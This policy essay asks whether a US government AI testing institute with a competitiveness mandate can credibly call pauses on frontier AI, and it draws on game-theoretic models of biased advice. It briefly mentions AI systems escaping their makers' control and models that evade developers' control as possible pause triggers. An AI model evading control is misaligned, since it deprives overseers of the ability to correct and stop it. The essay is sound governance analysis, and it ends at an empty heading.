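# Can a government AI institute with a national competitiveness mandate be trusted to call a pause?

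## The US institute, its tasks and what calling a pause would involve

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is a US government office that tests advanced AI models. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. CAISSI's staff check whether models from American and foreign companies could, for example, help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a chemical weapon. They also work under a competitiveness mandate, an official instruction to keep US industry ahead of foreign rivals.

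These duties could conflict. Suppose an American company gives the institute a new model to test before release. The testers find that it can coach an untrained person through making a nerve agent, and they have good reason to expect the same of its competitors' next models. The institute then declares that all frontier developers (companies training models at or near the highest level of capability) must stop training anything larger until they have a safeguard that works. A developer in China may doubt the declaration, suspecting that American companies will secretly keep training while it stops. An American voter may distrust the institute for a different reason, suspecting that it withheld earlier findings because they would have hurt American companies.

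### Three names in three years

The Biden administration announced the institute in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. It depended on companies' voluntary cooperation from the start. Leading developers agreed to share details of their models with it, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press report carried by ABC News (2026).

On November 20, 2024, in the institute's second year, NIST published *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, which announced a group of federal agencies that would test models together. In the release, Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, called safe AI "a public safety and national security imperative". The release also gives maintaining American leadership in AI as a goal of the testing. An interest in staying ahead was therefore present before the Trump administration took over the institute,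 though it was not yet a separate task.

That changed on June 3, 2025, when Raimondo's successor, Howard Lutnick, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The statement mentions national security repeatedly but never uses the phrase "public safety". The department still wanted the institute to look for threats in both US and foreign systems.

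Brad Carson, the president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" in a statement the group published that week. The institute's testing did continue, which supports his view, but the list of tasks that came with the new name was a change because it put the defense of American industry in writing.

The present name comes from an executive order President Trump signed on September 29, 2026, which replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The order covers agencies' letters, websites, reports and policy documents, but exempts existing rules, contracts and grants (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, 2026). NIST's general topic page on AI, which dates from 2017, is now titled *Super intelligence*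 and was last revised on the afternoon of September 30, the day after the order.

The institute's own name change is harder to date, because NIST's page on the institute doesn't say when it happened. ABC News used the new name on November 8, 2026, and wrote that the institute had gone by the old one "until recently", which puts the change in the six weeks or so after the order. Both "SI" and "AI" remain in use across the government. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found the two terms side by side on pages of the State and Energy departments in early December.

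### The six tasks

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the institute's official page, describes it as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing and joint research. Six tasks follow. In the order of the page, they are:

1. Write guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry develop voluntary standards. This is security work. One current product is a draft guide to measuring "uplift", the extra ability a model gives to a person who is trying to do something, in particular something harmful. NIST is taking comments on it until February 22, 2027.
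2. Sign voluntary agreements with developers and private evaluators, and lead unclassified tests for abilities that may threaten national security. This is testing, and a pause call would most likely begin here.
3. Assess what American and "adversary" systems can do, how widely people adopt foreign ones, and how the international competition stands. This is comparison with foreign rivals. The institute's evaluations of Chinese models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro belong under it.
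4. Examine adversaries' systems for vulnerabilities, foreign influence and backdoors (hidden functions that let an outsider misuse a system). This too is security work, though it concerns foreign products only.
5. Coordinate with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies on test methods and on the tests themselves. This is testing again. The group of agencies from November 2024 still exists, and by May 2026 it had participants from more than ten of them, according to NIST.
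6. Represent American interests abroad. This is advocacy for American industry.

The institute's last task is to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and to work with NIST staff to "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards".

Read strictly, neither half stops the institute from telling American companies to pause. The first is about foreign governments' rules, and it leaves room for judgment, since a rule can be burdensome and still necessary. But if a British or European regulator ordered a pause that covered American models, the natural reading of the clause is that the institute's staff should argue against it unless they thought it necessary. A month later, the same staff might have to ask British and European developers to accept an American call for a pause based on similar evidence.

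The clause on standards also affects the testing, because a standard for AI systems can set how to measure a dangerous ability and how much of it is too much. A pause call needs both. A foreign developer asked to pause could fairly point out that the office that set the threshold also has orders to make American standards prevail.

The institute's list of tasks in 2026 differs in only two ways from the one the U.S. Department of Commerce published in June 2025. It replaces "AI" with "SI" throughout, and it names "NIST staff" instead of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory as the institute's partner on voluntary and international standards. The new term does not change the institute's scope because, as Stanciuc noted, the September order defines SI as whatever US law already defines as AI. The laboratory may have been dropped because of an internal reorganisation, or the change may mean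 little. The sentence on foreign regulation is identical. The competitiveness mandate therefore dates from June 2025, and the "super intelligence" order merely carried it over.

The administration's AI Action Plan gave the institute seventeen assignments in addition to the six tasks. NIST groups the additional assignments under headings such as measurement science, security research and the analysis of global competition.

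ABC News reported in November 2026 that the institute gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart receives. That money pays for advocacy and foreign comparisons as well as tests of American models. Even if its staff are fair-minded, the institute could miss a danger because it has too few people to look for it, so the absence of a warning about a model is weak evidence that the model is safe. OpenAI, whose models the institute would be judging, has asked policymakers to give the institute more money and support.

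### The parts of a pause call

A pause call here means a public finding by an authorised body that frontier developers must stop a stated activity until a stated condition is met. None of the institute's six tasks mentions pause calls. If the institute made one tomorrow, it would have to improvise and settle at least four matters.

The first is the trigger, the result that would lead the institute to call a pause. In the nerve agent case, it might be that novices using the model complete most of the steps in a trial, while novices with only a search engine fail. If the institute published the trigger in advance, outsiders could check whether the result met it, instead of having to trust the institute to choose a trigger afterwards.

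The institute would also have to specify which companies must stop and what they must stop doing. The demand could be as narrow as halting the release of one model or as broad as halting all training above a certain size, which would affect companies whose models the institute has never seen. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of open-weight models, so calling a pause would not recover the copies people already have.

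A pause may last a fixed number of days or be open-ended. A fixed term is easier for companies to accept, but it can run out before anyone has solved the problem. The length of an open-ended pause depends entirely on the condition for lifting it, for instance that a safeguard withstands a month of attempts to break it. Someone has to judge whether a company has met that condition. If the institute is the judge, it can favor a company when lifting a pause as easily as when calling one, for example by clearing an American model in a week and a foreign one in a year.

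The wording of the institute's tasks narrows what could trigger a pause. Its national security tests are to focus on "demonstrable risks", and the page gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. The nerve agent case fits this wording. But the strongest reason for stopping a training run is often a danger that nobody can demonstrate yet, because the model that would pose it does not exist. An institute that followed its instructions closely would therefore find it easier to call for a halt to a finished model's release than to the next model's training. The page introduces its examples with "such as", which leaves the list open, so a model that evades its developer's control could also count if a test showed it doing so.

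### Finding, announcing and compelling

Calling a pause that actually stopped anyone would involve three separate acts: finding the danger, which is a technical job; announcing it, which takes permission to publish; and compelling the companies to stop, which takes legal power. In American car safety, one agency does all three. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls, shares the data with the public and sets national standards. ABC News drew this comparison in its report on the institute.

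The institute can find grounds for a pause as long as companies give it access to their models. NIST says leading developers work with it "on a voluntary basis" when it tests their most capable models before release. The institute may not be able to announce what it finds. By November 2026 it had stopped publishing its research, and former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

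The institute has no power to compel. Its standards and agreements are voluntary, and the administration has passed up chances to add something firmer. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an order on AI and security, published in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14409* (2026). It "encourages" developers of advanced models to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Earlier drafts had set 90 days. In September, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. As of early November, the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies, ABC News reported.

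An order to stop would therefore have to come from another part of the government or from a new law. At the start of December 2026, Giella reported that Senator Bernie Sanders had called on Congress to pause advanced AI, but one senator's call is not binding. For now, a pause call from the institute would be advice. It would work only as far as developers, customers, investors and other governments chose to act on it, which is why the institute's credibility matters so much. A regulator with legal force can stop a company that disagrees with it, but the institute would have to persuade the company, or enough other people to put pressure on it.

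*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposed pauses triggered by failed tests before any of these arrangements existed, in the months when the Biden administration was setting up the institute. Under the proposal, evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses some of its research and development, and the other developers learn of the failure and pause related work. They all study the capability and put precautions in place, and they resume only after reaching certain safety thresholds.

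Alaga and Schuett described four ways to hold developers to a pause. One relied on public pressure alone, another on an agreement among the developers, and the most demanding on a legal requirement. In the remaining version, a single outside auditor would test the models of several developers, all of whom had agreed beforehand to pause if any model failed. The auditor would need no state power because the companies had already bound themselves. Alaga and Schuett warned, however, that competitors who agree to stop work together may break antitrust law.

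Like the auditor in the 2023 proposal, the US institute examines models from several competing companies, but those companies have not promised to stop when a rival's model fails. Their agreements with the institute, as NIST describes them, are about testing. The proposed auditor also had no national industry to promote. Companies from several countries could have hired it together, and dismissed it together if they thought it favored one of them.

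## What neutrality means for a body that calls a pause

Even a jointly hired auditor would depend for its income on the companies it judged, so it could be free of national bias but still open to commercial bias. Calling a regulator "independent" tends to hide such differences. The OECD's *Being an Independent Regulator* (2016) compares regulators to referees who must act "without conflict of interest, bias or undue influence". These conditions are separate, since a referee who has bet on the match has a conflict of interest but may still call every foul correctly.

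### Five properties

Competence is the ability to judge correctly whether a model is dangerous. It requires skilled staff, money and access to the models, and a fair-minded body can lack all three. Britain's AI Security Institute, the counterpart of the US institute, has documented AI capabilities that exceed its own evaluators' expertise, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026). Evaluators in that position could treat every developer alike and still miss the same danger in every model.

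A body is independent if no superior can dictate, delay or suppress its findings. Suppose the testers in the nerve agent case get the right result, but an official holds back their report until the model is on sale. The testers are competent, and they may have judged the company as they would any other, but the body they work for is not independent.

Neutrality means judging every developer by the same standard, whatever its nationality or political standing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) discusses a more exact definition of impartiality from the philosopher Bernard Gert. A person is impartial in a certain respect, toward a certain group, if the person's actions in that respect are not influenced by which members of the group gain or lose from them. Anyone who calls the institute neutral therefore has to say toward which developers and in which activities.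 The institute might be impartial among American companies but not among a group that includes Z.ai, a Chinese developer. It might also run identical tests on every developer but be selective about whose results it publishes.

A body can be independent without being neutral. Imagine an American AI board whose members serve fixed terms and whom nobody can overrule. If they give American companies the benefit of the doubt out of patriotism, they treat Chinese companies less favorably even though no superior has interfered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people commonly regard loyalty to one's country as a virtue, although it is a clear example of partiality. In the common view, impartiality is a duty mostly for people in particular roles, such as judges, umpires and representatives of public institutions.

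Even scrupulous staff can enforce a biased rule. The philosopher Brad Hooker distinguishes applying a rule impartially from being able to justify it impartially. If the institute's trigger covered only open-weight models, its staff could apply it without favor, but it would still affect companies like Z.ai, which released its GLM-5.2 model with open weights in June 2026, according to NIST. It would not affect companies that kept equally capable models private. There may be a good reason for such a rule, since nobody can recall released weights, but that reason would have to concern the danger, not the companies' nationality.

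A body has no stake in the outcome if neither it nor the people it answers to gain or lose by its decision. Having no stake differs from being neutral, because a stake is only a reason to suspect bias. A judge who owns shares in a company may still rule against it. And a panel in a country with no frontier developers would have little commercial stake in a pause, but it might be harsher on Chinese companies because its members distrust the Chinese government.

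*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for private auditors of AI companies, recommends safeguards against such conflicts, including public registers of interests, waiting periods for people who move between an auditor and a company it audits, and limits on the other services an auditor may provide. If the US institute were a private firm, it would have difficulty meeting the last of these, because it tests American companies' models and also defends those companies' interests abroad.

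The remaining property is that outsiders can see enough to have good reason to believe the body is competent, independent, neutral and without a stake. If an institute tested every model fairly but kept all the results secret, a developer in China could not tell it apart from a biased one. That is a serious problem for a body whose pause calls are only advice.

### Security and competitiveness

The US institute has both a security mandate and a competitiveness mandate. The security mandate requires it to protect the country from serious harm, whatever the source. In the nerve agent case, an American model that helps a poisoner is as dangerous as a Chinese one, so the security mandate gives the institute a reason to stop it. Under the competitiveness mandate, the institute also has to weigh that danger against the months the American company would lose.

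People with security backgrounds do sometimes favor restraint. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier's Future* (September 2026) that companies' voluntary commitments are only a start and that security will require enforceable standards and independent oversight.

The institute's safety and competitiveness mandates often call for the same action, such as keeping a dangerous foreign model out of American computers or fixing an American model whose faults would drive customers away. "Safety is how trust is earned," Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at the White House, as reported by Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The mandates conflict when the dangerous model is American, the people it harms are not its customers,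 and a foreign rival is close behind. Those are also roughly the conditions under which the institute would most need to call a pause.

Officials can blur the line between competitiveness and security by treating a lead in AI as a security asset. If staying ahead of China keeps Americans safe, then anything that slows American companies also makes Americans less safe. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this view the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it assumes that a lead lasts, that safeguards slow companies down a great deal, and that speed provides more security than safeguards would. Abiri rejects all three assumptions. Against the first, he points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems had shrunk from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months.

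The U.S. Department of Commerce combined the aims when it renamed the institute in 2025. Lutnick said the institute would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation" while keeping AI systems secure. Someone who has worked to enhance a product has a reason to be generous when evaluating it.

A security mandate alone would not make the institute neutral, however. Such a mandate is meant to protect Americans, and the institute's version singles out the systems of "adversaries" for extra scrutiny. A Chinese developer could object to that even if the US government had no interest in market share.

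### The argument for distrust

The case against trusting the institute's pause calls runs as follows:

1. A pause costs the American AI industry some or all of its lead.
2. The institute has orders to protect that lead.
3. A body with such orders will under-call (fail to call a pause when the evidence warrants one) or call selectively (against some developers and not others in the same position).
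4. The institute's audiences know this.
5. So they will trust neither its calls nor its silences.

How much of its lead a country loses by pausing depends on how fast others catch up. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. Such a lead might outlast a seven-month pause, as Gan explains in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026). In Gan's model, a follower advances partly through its own research and partly by picking up what the leader has learned, absorbing roughly a tenth of the remaining gap each month. As the gap narrows, there is less to pick up, so the follower slows down.

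Gan borrows a scenario in which the follower is six months behind and needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. For both figures to hold in the model, about 81% of the follower's initial progress has to come from the leader's knowledge. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months to catch up. These numbers are illustrative, not measured, but they support a modest version of the premise, which is that a one-sided pause shrinks the leader's lead and eliminates it if the pause is long enough.

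A catastrophe would destroy the lead as well. Gan's main scenario assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe if the leader develops AI at full speed until it surpasses the best human scientists. At those odds, even an official who cared only about staying ahead should want to stop, at least if the rival stopped too. If the rival keeps racing, some limits on the leader reduce the leader's own risk in Gan's model but increase the world's risk. This is one reason to agree with *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that international cooperation is essential to avoiding catastrophic risks.

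The reply works for disasters large enough to end the race, but not for the nerve agent case. A chemical attack that killed a thousand people would be horrific, but the American lead in AI would survive it. The institute's tests for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological weapons can reveal dangers of that size, so the premise still holds in many of the cases where the institute might find grounds for a pause.

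If foreign developers paused too, neither side would lose ground to the other. But they would join only if they trusted the institute's call. Distrust of the institute therefore makes a pause more harmful to national competitiveness, which gives the institute another reason not to call one.

Whether the institute has orders to protect the American lead in AI is partly a matter of interpretation. Its written tasks don't forbid a pause for American companies, but its superiors more clearly want to keep the lead. Basu wrote that Trump increasingly treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy, and ABC News reported that the White House answered questions about the institute by promising "continued U.S. leadership on SI".

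The institute's list of tasks is also unranked. Biber (2009) points out in *Too Many Things to Do* that Congress did set a priority for the National Park Service, which must provide for visitors' enjoyment, but only in ways that leave the parks unimpaired. The institute has no comparable instruction for a case in which Americans' safety conflicts with maintaining the American lead.

A mandate to promote national competitiveness goes further than the stake every government has in its own industry. Once that general interest becomes a written task, superiors can judge staff by how well they perform it. A defender of the institute could rightly say that if a national interest were enough to disqualify a body, no national institute could ever call a pause. British ministers created their institute without legislation, and its mandate shifted twice in 15 months. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential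 Opacity* recounts how its independence came into question under parliamentary scrutiny.

### What agencies with several goals neglect

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) study what happens when superiors reward some tasks and cannot see others. They give the example of teachers whose pay depends on their students' test scores. Critics of such schemes expect teachers to drill the basic skills on the test and stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, which the test doesn't measure.

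A stripped-down version of their model has two tasks. Let t₁ and t₂ be the effort a worker puts into each, b₁ and b₂ the reward for a unit of that effort, and C the personal cost of the total. The worker chooses t₁ and t₂ to make this as large as possible:

b₁t₁ + b₂t₂ − C(t₁ + t₂)

An hour is equally tiring on either task, so if b₁ is larger than b₂, every hour goes to the first task. The worker need not dislike the second task or think it unimportant. It is enough that the employer can't measure it and so can't reward it. (The full model adds errors in measurement and the worker's dislike of risk.)

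Biber applied this theory to federal agencies. Their rewards are bigger budgets and wider powers, and their punishments include hostile hearings in Congress and the removal of political appointees. Biber concluded that agencies will neglect hard-to-measure goals that interfere with easier-to-measure ones. This can happen even if industry has no hold over the agency and its staff want exactly what Congress wants.

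Calling a pause on an American company fits that description. Superiors can count the international standards that follow an American draft, but not the attacks that a pause prevented, because when a pause succeeds, only the delay is visible. Calling one on an American company also makes the institute's work for American industry harder, so the theory predicts that the institute will call too few. Pauses on Chinese companies are no easier to measure, but they don't set American industry back, so the theory also predicts that the institute will call them more readily on Chinese companies than on American ones.

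By the same reasoning, the outlook is better for the tests themselves. Methods developed on a Chinese model also work on an American one, so testing one helps with testing the other. The institute could become good at finding dangers but remain bad at announcing them. A competitiveness mandate also gives it no reason to favor one American company over another. If the institute did favor one, political pressure would be a more likely cause than the mandate.

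Some evidence suggests that agencies perform worse when their duties conflict. In *Structured to Fail?*, Carrigan (2012) compared US federal agencies using the White House budget office's ratings of their programs and found that regulators with other major functions were worse at meeting their goals. *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* suggests one reason is that staff who must both support and restrain the same people are less sure how their work connects to the agency's priorities.

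These findings support a weaker claim than the premise. They show poorer performance, but confused staff could call needless pauses as easily as miss necessary ones. Carrigan also found that combining functions can work better than splitting them when the work needs close coordination, and that an agency's priorities depend on politicians' and voters' preferences as well as its internal conflicts.

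The best reason to doubt the premise is that scientists may follow the norms of their profession instead of the mandate. A toxicologist at the institute gains little from an American company's market share and could lose colleagues' respect by suppressing a result. The theory partly supports this doubt, because Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that a fixed wage can be the best contract when part of a job is hard to measure. A fixed wage gives the worker no reason to neglect that part, and most civil servants are paid in roughly that way. But the toxicologist doesn't decide whether to publish. Professional norms therefore do less to ensure that a finding is announced than to protect the finding itself, since the people who make that decision are more exposed to political pressure. A president can dismiss appointees and shrink a budget request.

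### From bias to distrust

The mandate is on the institute's web page, so any foreign government can read it. Many American voters have probably never heard of the institute, but ABC News reported in November 2026 that critics feared officials would alter or mute its findings in deference to the tech industry.

An audience that knows the mandate still doesn't know how it affects the findings. To find out, they would need to see how the institute had treated comparable American and Chinese models, or repeat some of its tests. If the staff have resisted the mandate's pressure, people who have read only the mandate will trust them too little.

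The conclusion also claims too much, because it ignores the direction of the bias. If the premises are right, the institute is biased against pausing American companies. Its silence about an American model then means little, because it might well have stayed silent whether or not a pause was warranted. But a call to pause an American model would deserve attention, as a car dealer's advice not to buy a car does, because the institute would be acting against the industry it has orders to promote.

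How much attention a call for a pause gets depends on how often the institute would make one when there was no danger. It also depends on whether the audience believes the call hurts American companies. A Chinese developer who expects those companies to keep training in secret will not see the call as a sacrifice.

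## How much a pause call from a biased institute tells its audience

An institute with a mandate to promote its country's AI industry acts against its own interest when it calls for a pause that harms that industry. Economists and political scientists have worked out when such advice deserves extra weight. Most of their models assume that the adviser has its own aims and that the audience can reason about them, but not that the adviser is honest.

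### Advice from an interested party

Suppose a sender knows how dangerous an AI model is, and a receiver has to decide what to do about it. The decision affects both, but they want somewhat different things. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models the general form of this situation. The receiver knows which way the sender is biased and takes that into account when interpreting every message, and sending a message does not itself affect either party's payoff.

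The sender in the model divides the scale into ranges and reveals only which range contains the value. The receiver can learn more as the two sides' preferences get closer, provided both settle on the most informative way of communicating. Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in part of the original proof, but they repaired it and confirmed the theorem.

Suppose danger runs from 0 to 1, with every level equally likely. The public wants precautions exactly as strict as the danger, and the institute wants them 0.1 laxer to spare American companies. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between the precautions taken and the ones it wants. If the public took the institute's figures at face value, the institute would report 0.5 when the danger was 0.6, so the public can't rely on them. The institute can credibly send at most two messages, "pause" when the danger is above some cutoff c and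 "no pause" when it is below.

On hearing "pause", the public sets precautions at the average danger above the cutoff, (1 + c)/2. On hearing "no pause", it sets them at c/2. When the danger is exactly c, the institute must be indifferent between these responses, so its preferred level has to lie midway between them:

c − 0.1 = ½ × [c/2 + (1 + c)/2], which gives c = 0.7

An unbiased institute limited to the same two messages would put the cutoff at 0.5. Bias therefore makes calls rarer, but it raises the average danger when the institute calls a pause from 0.75 to 0.85, and the average danger when it stays silent from 0.25 to 0.35. If the institute wanted precautions 0.25 laxer than the public did, the cutoff would reach 1 and the institute would never call a pause.

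### The value of a friendly adviser

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the receiver learns most from a sender with similar preferences. In a 1985 article, the political scientist Randall Calvert asked how a rational decision maker should use advice that takes resources to get and is sometimes wrong. He assumed only that the decision maker tries to get the best outcome, not that biased advice is easier to get or more pleasant to hear. He found that, under certain reasonable circumstances, the decision maker should consult advisers with the same leanings.

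Biased advice is valuable when it is unexpected. If an adviser who favors a policy rejects it, the rejection may be "enough to reverse prior preferences", in Calvert's words. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied the idea to foreign policy and argued that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can alert a leader to a proposal's dangers in a way that a neutral adviser cannot.

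*Audi Alteram Partem* (Montanari and Nunnari, 2024) experimentally tests a model in which each source tells the truth when it knows the answer and gives its favorite answer when it doesn't. Such a source, if friendly to industry, would report danger only if it knew of danger, so its warning would be conclusive. Its reassurance would be much weaker evidence, because it would also give that reassurance when it didn't know. Someone who already thinks an AI model is probably safe does better to consult the friendly source than the hostile one, unless the hostile one is sufficiently more reliable.

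An adviser can be too biased to be useful. *Learning and signalling by advisor selection* (Letterie and Swank, 1997) builds on Calvert's model with a game in which a policymaker leans toward a project and an adviser knows its hidden costs. If the adviser strongly opposes the project from the start, the policymaker ignores the objection and goes ahead, because such an adviser would have objected to almost anything. A policymaker who wants only to make the right decision does best with an adviser who has exactly the same leaning. But to persuade a skeptical parliament, the policymaker may have to pick someone closer to parliament's view.

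Applied to AI, this suggests that an administration keen on American dominance would have trouble dismissing a pause call from its own institute, but could dismiss one based on the same evidence from a campaign group that has demanded a pause for years.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that 10% of new frontier models are dangerous enough to warrant a pause. A neutral institute calls a pause in 80% of the dangerous cases and, by mistake, in 5% of the safe ones. If d and s stand for those two rates, then:

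chance of danger after a call = (0.10 × d) ÷ (0.10 × d + 0.90 × s)

Out of 1,000 models, 100 are dangerous and 900 are safe. The neutral institute calls a pause on 80 of the dangerous models and 45 of the safe ones, so 80 of its 125 calls are right.

An institute that is reluctant to hurt its own industry might call a pause in only 40% of dangerous cases and 1% of safe ones. A third institute might also call a pause in 40% of dangerous cases, but in 8% of safe ones, because it has ulterior reasons such as halting foreign rivals or punishing one company. All these rates are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

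| Institute | Chance of danger after a call | Chance of danger after silence |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral (80% and 5%) | 80 ÷ (80 + 45) = 64% | 20 ÷ (20 + 855) = 2.3% |
| Reluctant (40% and 1%) | 40 ÷ (40 + 9) = 82% | 60 ÷ (60 + 891) = 6.3% |
| Ulterior motive (40% and 8%) | 40 ÷ (40 + 72) = 36% | 60 ÷ (60 + 828) = 6.8% |

A pause call from the reluctant institute is more credible than one from the neutral institute, but the reluctant institute is worse at its job. It misses 60 of the 100 dangerous models, three times as many as the neutral institute, so its silence is less reassuring.

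Which institute is more useful depends on how sure of danger the audience must be before it acts. A government that would stop its companies only if the chance of danger were above 70% would ignore the neutral institute's call and act on the reluctant one's, which illustrates Calvert's point. A more cautious government might allow a release only if the chance were below 5%. It would accept the neutral institute's silence as sufficient reassurance, but not the reluctant institute's. A government that acts at 50% would act on either call, and the neutral institute is more useful to it because it catches twice as many dangerous models.

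A call's credibility depends on how much more likely the institute is to make it in a dangerous case than in a safe one. That ratio is 16 for the neutral institute and 40 for the reluctant one. Reluctance thus makes calls more credible only if it removes a larger share of false calls than of true ones. That is plausible if the staff respond to their mandate by demanding stronger evidence. It is less plausible if they judge the evidence normally and an official then blocks half their calls regardless of its strength. The institute would then call in 40% of dangerous cases and 2.5% of safe ones. A call would raise the chance of danger to 64%, the same as a neutral institute's would, while silence would leave it at 6.4%. ABC News reported a fear of officials muting findings, which is closer to this second kind of reluctance. If officials blocked the most alarming findings first, the remaining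 calls would be weaker evidence of danger than a neutral institute's.

Real audiences do seem to believe people more when they speak against their own side. *Rumors and Health Care Reform* (Berinsky, 2015) describes a 2010 test of corrections to the false rumor that President Obama's health care law would set up "death panels" to decide who deserved treatment. When Republicans, who opposed the law, denied the rumor, both Republicans and Democrats became more willing to reject it. According to a later summary (Berinsky, 2017), a correction from a Democratic source lowered overall support for the law. Repeating the rumor strengthened it even alongside a correction, so the choice of speaker could not undo all the harm of discussing it.

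Evidence from foreign policy supports this. Chapman (2009), in *Audience Beliefs and International Organization Legitimacy*, studied US presidents' approval ratings around military disputes from 1946 to 2001. Approval rose more with United Nations Security Council support when the preferences of the council's veto-holding members were further from America's. Americans apparently learned more from the council's support when the council was less inclined to give it.

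The theory behind that finding is shakier than the finding itself. In *Information and International Institutions Revisited*, Fey, Jo and Kenkel (2012) found errors in an earlier model by Chapman and solved it again. In some of the correct solutions, the institution's leanings don't change its effect on the public, because the audience acts the same way whatever the institution announces. The correction doesn't affect the polling data, but it shows that an audience can end up ignoring an institution and that rational behavior alone won't necessarily change this.

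### Suspicion of another motive

The institute with ulterior motives is no better at finding danger than the reluctant one, but it makes eight times as many false calls, so its calls leave the audience thinking the model is probably safe. The June 2026 order against two models from the American developer Anthropic drew this kind of suspicion.

In practice, outsiders won't know which institute they are dealing with. Suppose they think there is a one-in-four chance that it has an ulterior motive and otherwise take it to be merely reluctant. The rate of false calls they should expect is:

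0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 8% = 2.75%

A call then raises the audience's estimate of the chance of danger to about 62%, slightly less than a neutral institute's call would. On these numbers, a suspicion of about 21% is enough to cancel the extra weight a call carries because it goes against the institute's interest.

A pause call gives its audience more reason to suspect the institute of an ulterior motive. An institute with such a motive calls a pause 112 times per 1,000 models, compared with 49 for the reluctant one. In this example, a call raises the chance of an ulterior motive from 25% to 43%.

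Investors have a similar problem with stock analysts, who may want to inform them or to push up a share price. *An Analysis of Stock Recommendations* (Morgan and Stocken, 2003) showed that any uncertainty about an analyst's incentives makes full disclosure impossible. Under certain conditions, an analyst whose interests match the investors' can convince them of bad news about a stock, but never of good news. By analogy, a fair-minded US institute might be able to persuade people that an American model was dangerous, but not that it was safe. For Chinese models the problem would be reversed, since outsiders would suspect the institute of wanting to find fault.

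An institute that is neutral between companies can still have a motive to exaggerate. *Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd, 2003) studies mediators who warn one side in a dispute that its opponent will fight. A mediator who has no favorite and wants to prevent war has good reason to give this warning whether or not it is true, because frightened parties make concessions. Both sides know this and discount the warning.

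A pause call would also tell its audience little if it came from an institute that cared only about preventing disasters. If that institute called a pause in 80% of dangerous cases and 15% of safe ones, a call would raise the chance of danger to only 37%, about the same as a call from the institute with ulterior motives. Its silence would lower the chance to 2.5%. The 5% rate in the worked example therefore describes an institute that is neutral between companies and also wants to avoid needless pauses.

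### Audiences that disagree

Kydd argued that a party will believe a mediator who counsels restraint only if the mediator is on its side. In 1982, the US secretary of state, Alexander Haig, sent word to Argentina's ruling general that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. The warning was true, but the general knew that the United States sympathized with Britain and didn't believe it. In 1999, Russia's envoy, Viktor Chernomyrdin, helped persuade Yugoslavia's president, Slobodan Milosevic, to accept NATO's terms. Kydd attributed Chernomyrdin's success to Russia's known sympathy for Serbia, then part of Yugoslavia, although he noted that another scholar disagreed.

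The US institute would be a friendly adviser to American companies and a hostile one to Chinese companies. American executives should take its call to stop seriously because it comes from an office that exists partly to help them. Chinese executives hearing the same warning are closer to the position of the Argentine general. A single call for everyone to pause therefore goes against the institute's bias only for the American part of its audience.

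People also start from different estimates of the danger. Someone who thought there was a 1% chance that a model was dangerous would raise that to 29% after a call from the reluctant institute. Someone who started at 50% would go to 98% after a call, or down to 38% if the institute stayed silent. Both would be applying Bayes' rule correctly, with the same view of the institute, so a call can leave the public divided even if nobody doubts the staff's honesty.

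Differences of opinion can also affect the testing. In *Opinions as Incentives*, Che and Kartik (2007) considered advisers who want the same outcome as the decision maker but start from different beliefs. In their model, a larger difference makes the adviser work harder to find evidence but reveal less of it. If the institute's staff were more confident in American models than the public was, they might test those models thoroughly in the hope of proving the public wrong, then withhold results that didn't. Che and Kartik still concluded that some difference of opinion is better than none.

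More basically, many people don't reason about bias the way these models assume. In *How Do People Choose Between Biased Information Sources?*, Charness, Oprea and Yuksel (2018) had people choose between two sources with opposite biases before guessing a fact. Participants often chose the less useful source, and their most common mistake was to look for confirmation whether or not it would help them. People who already distrust the government might never realize that a call against American industry deserves more credit than other official statements.

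### Calls that companies can evade

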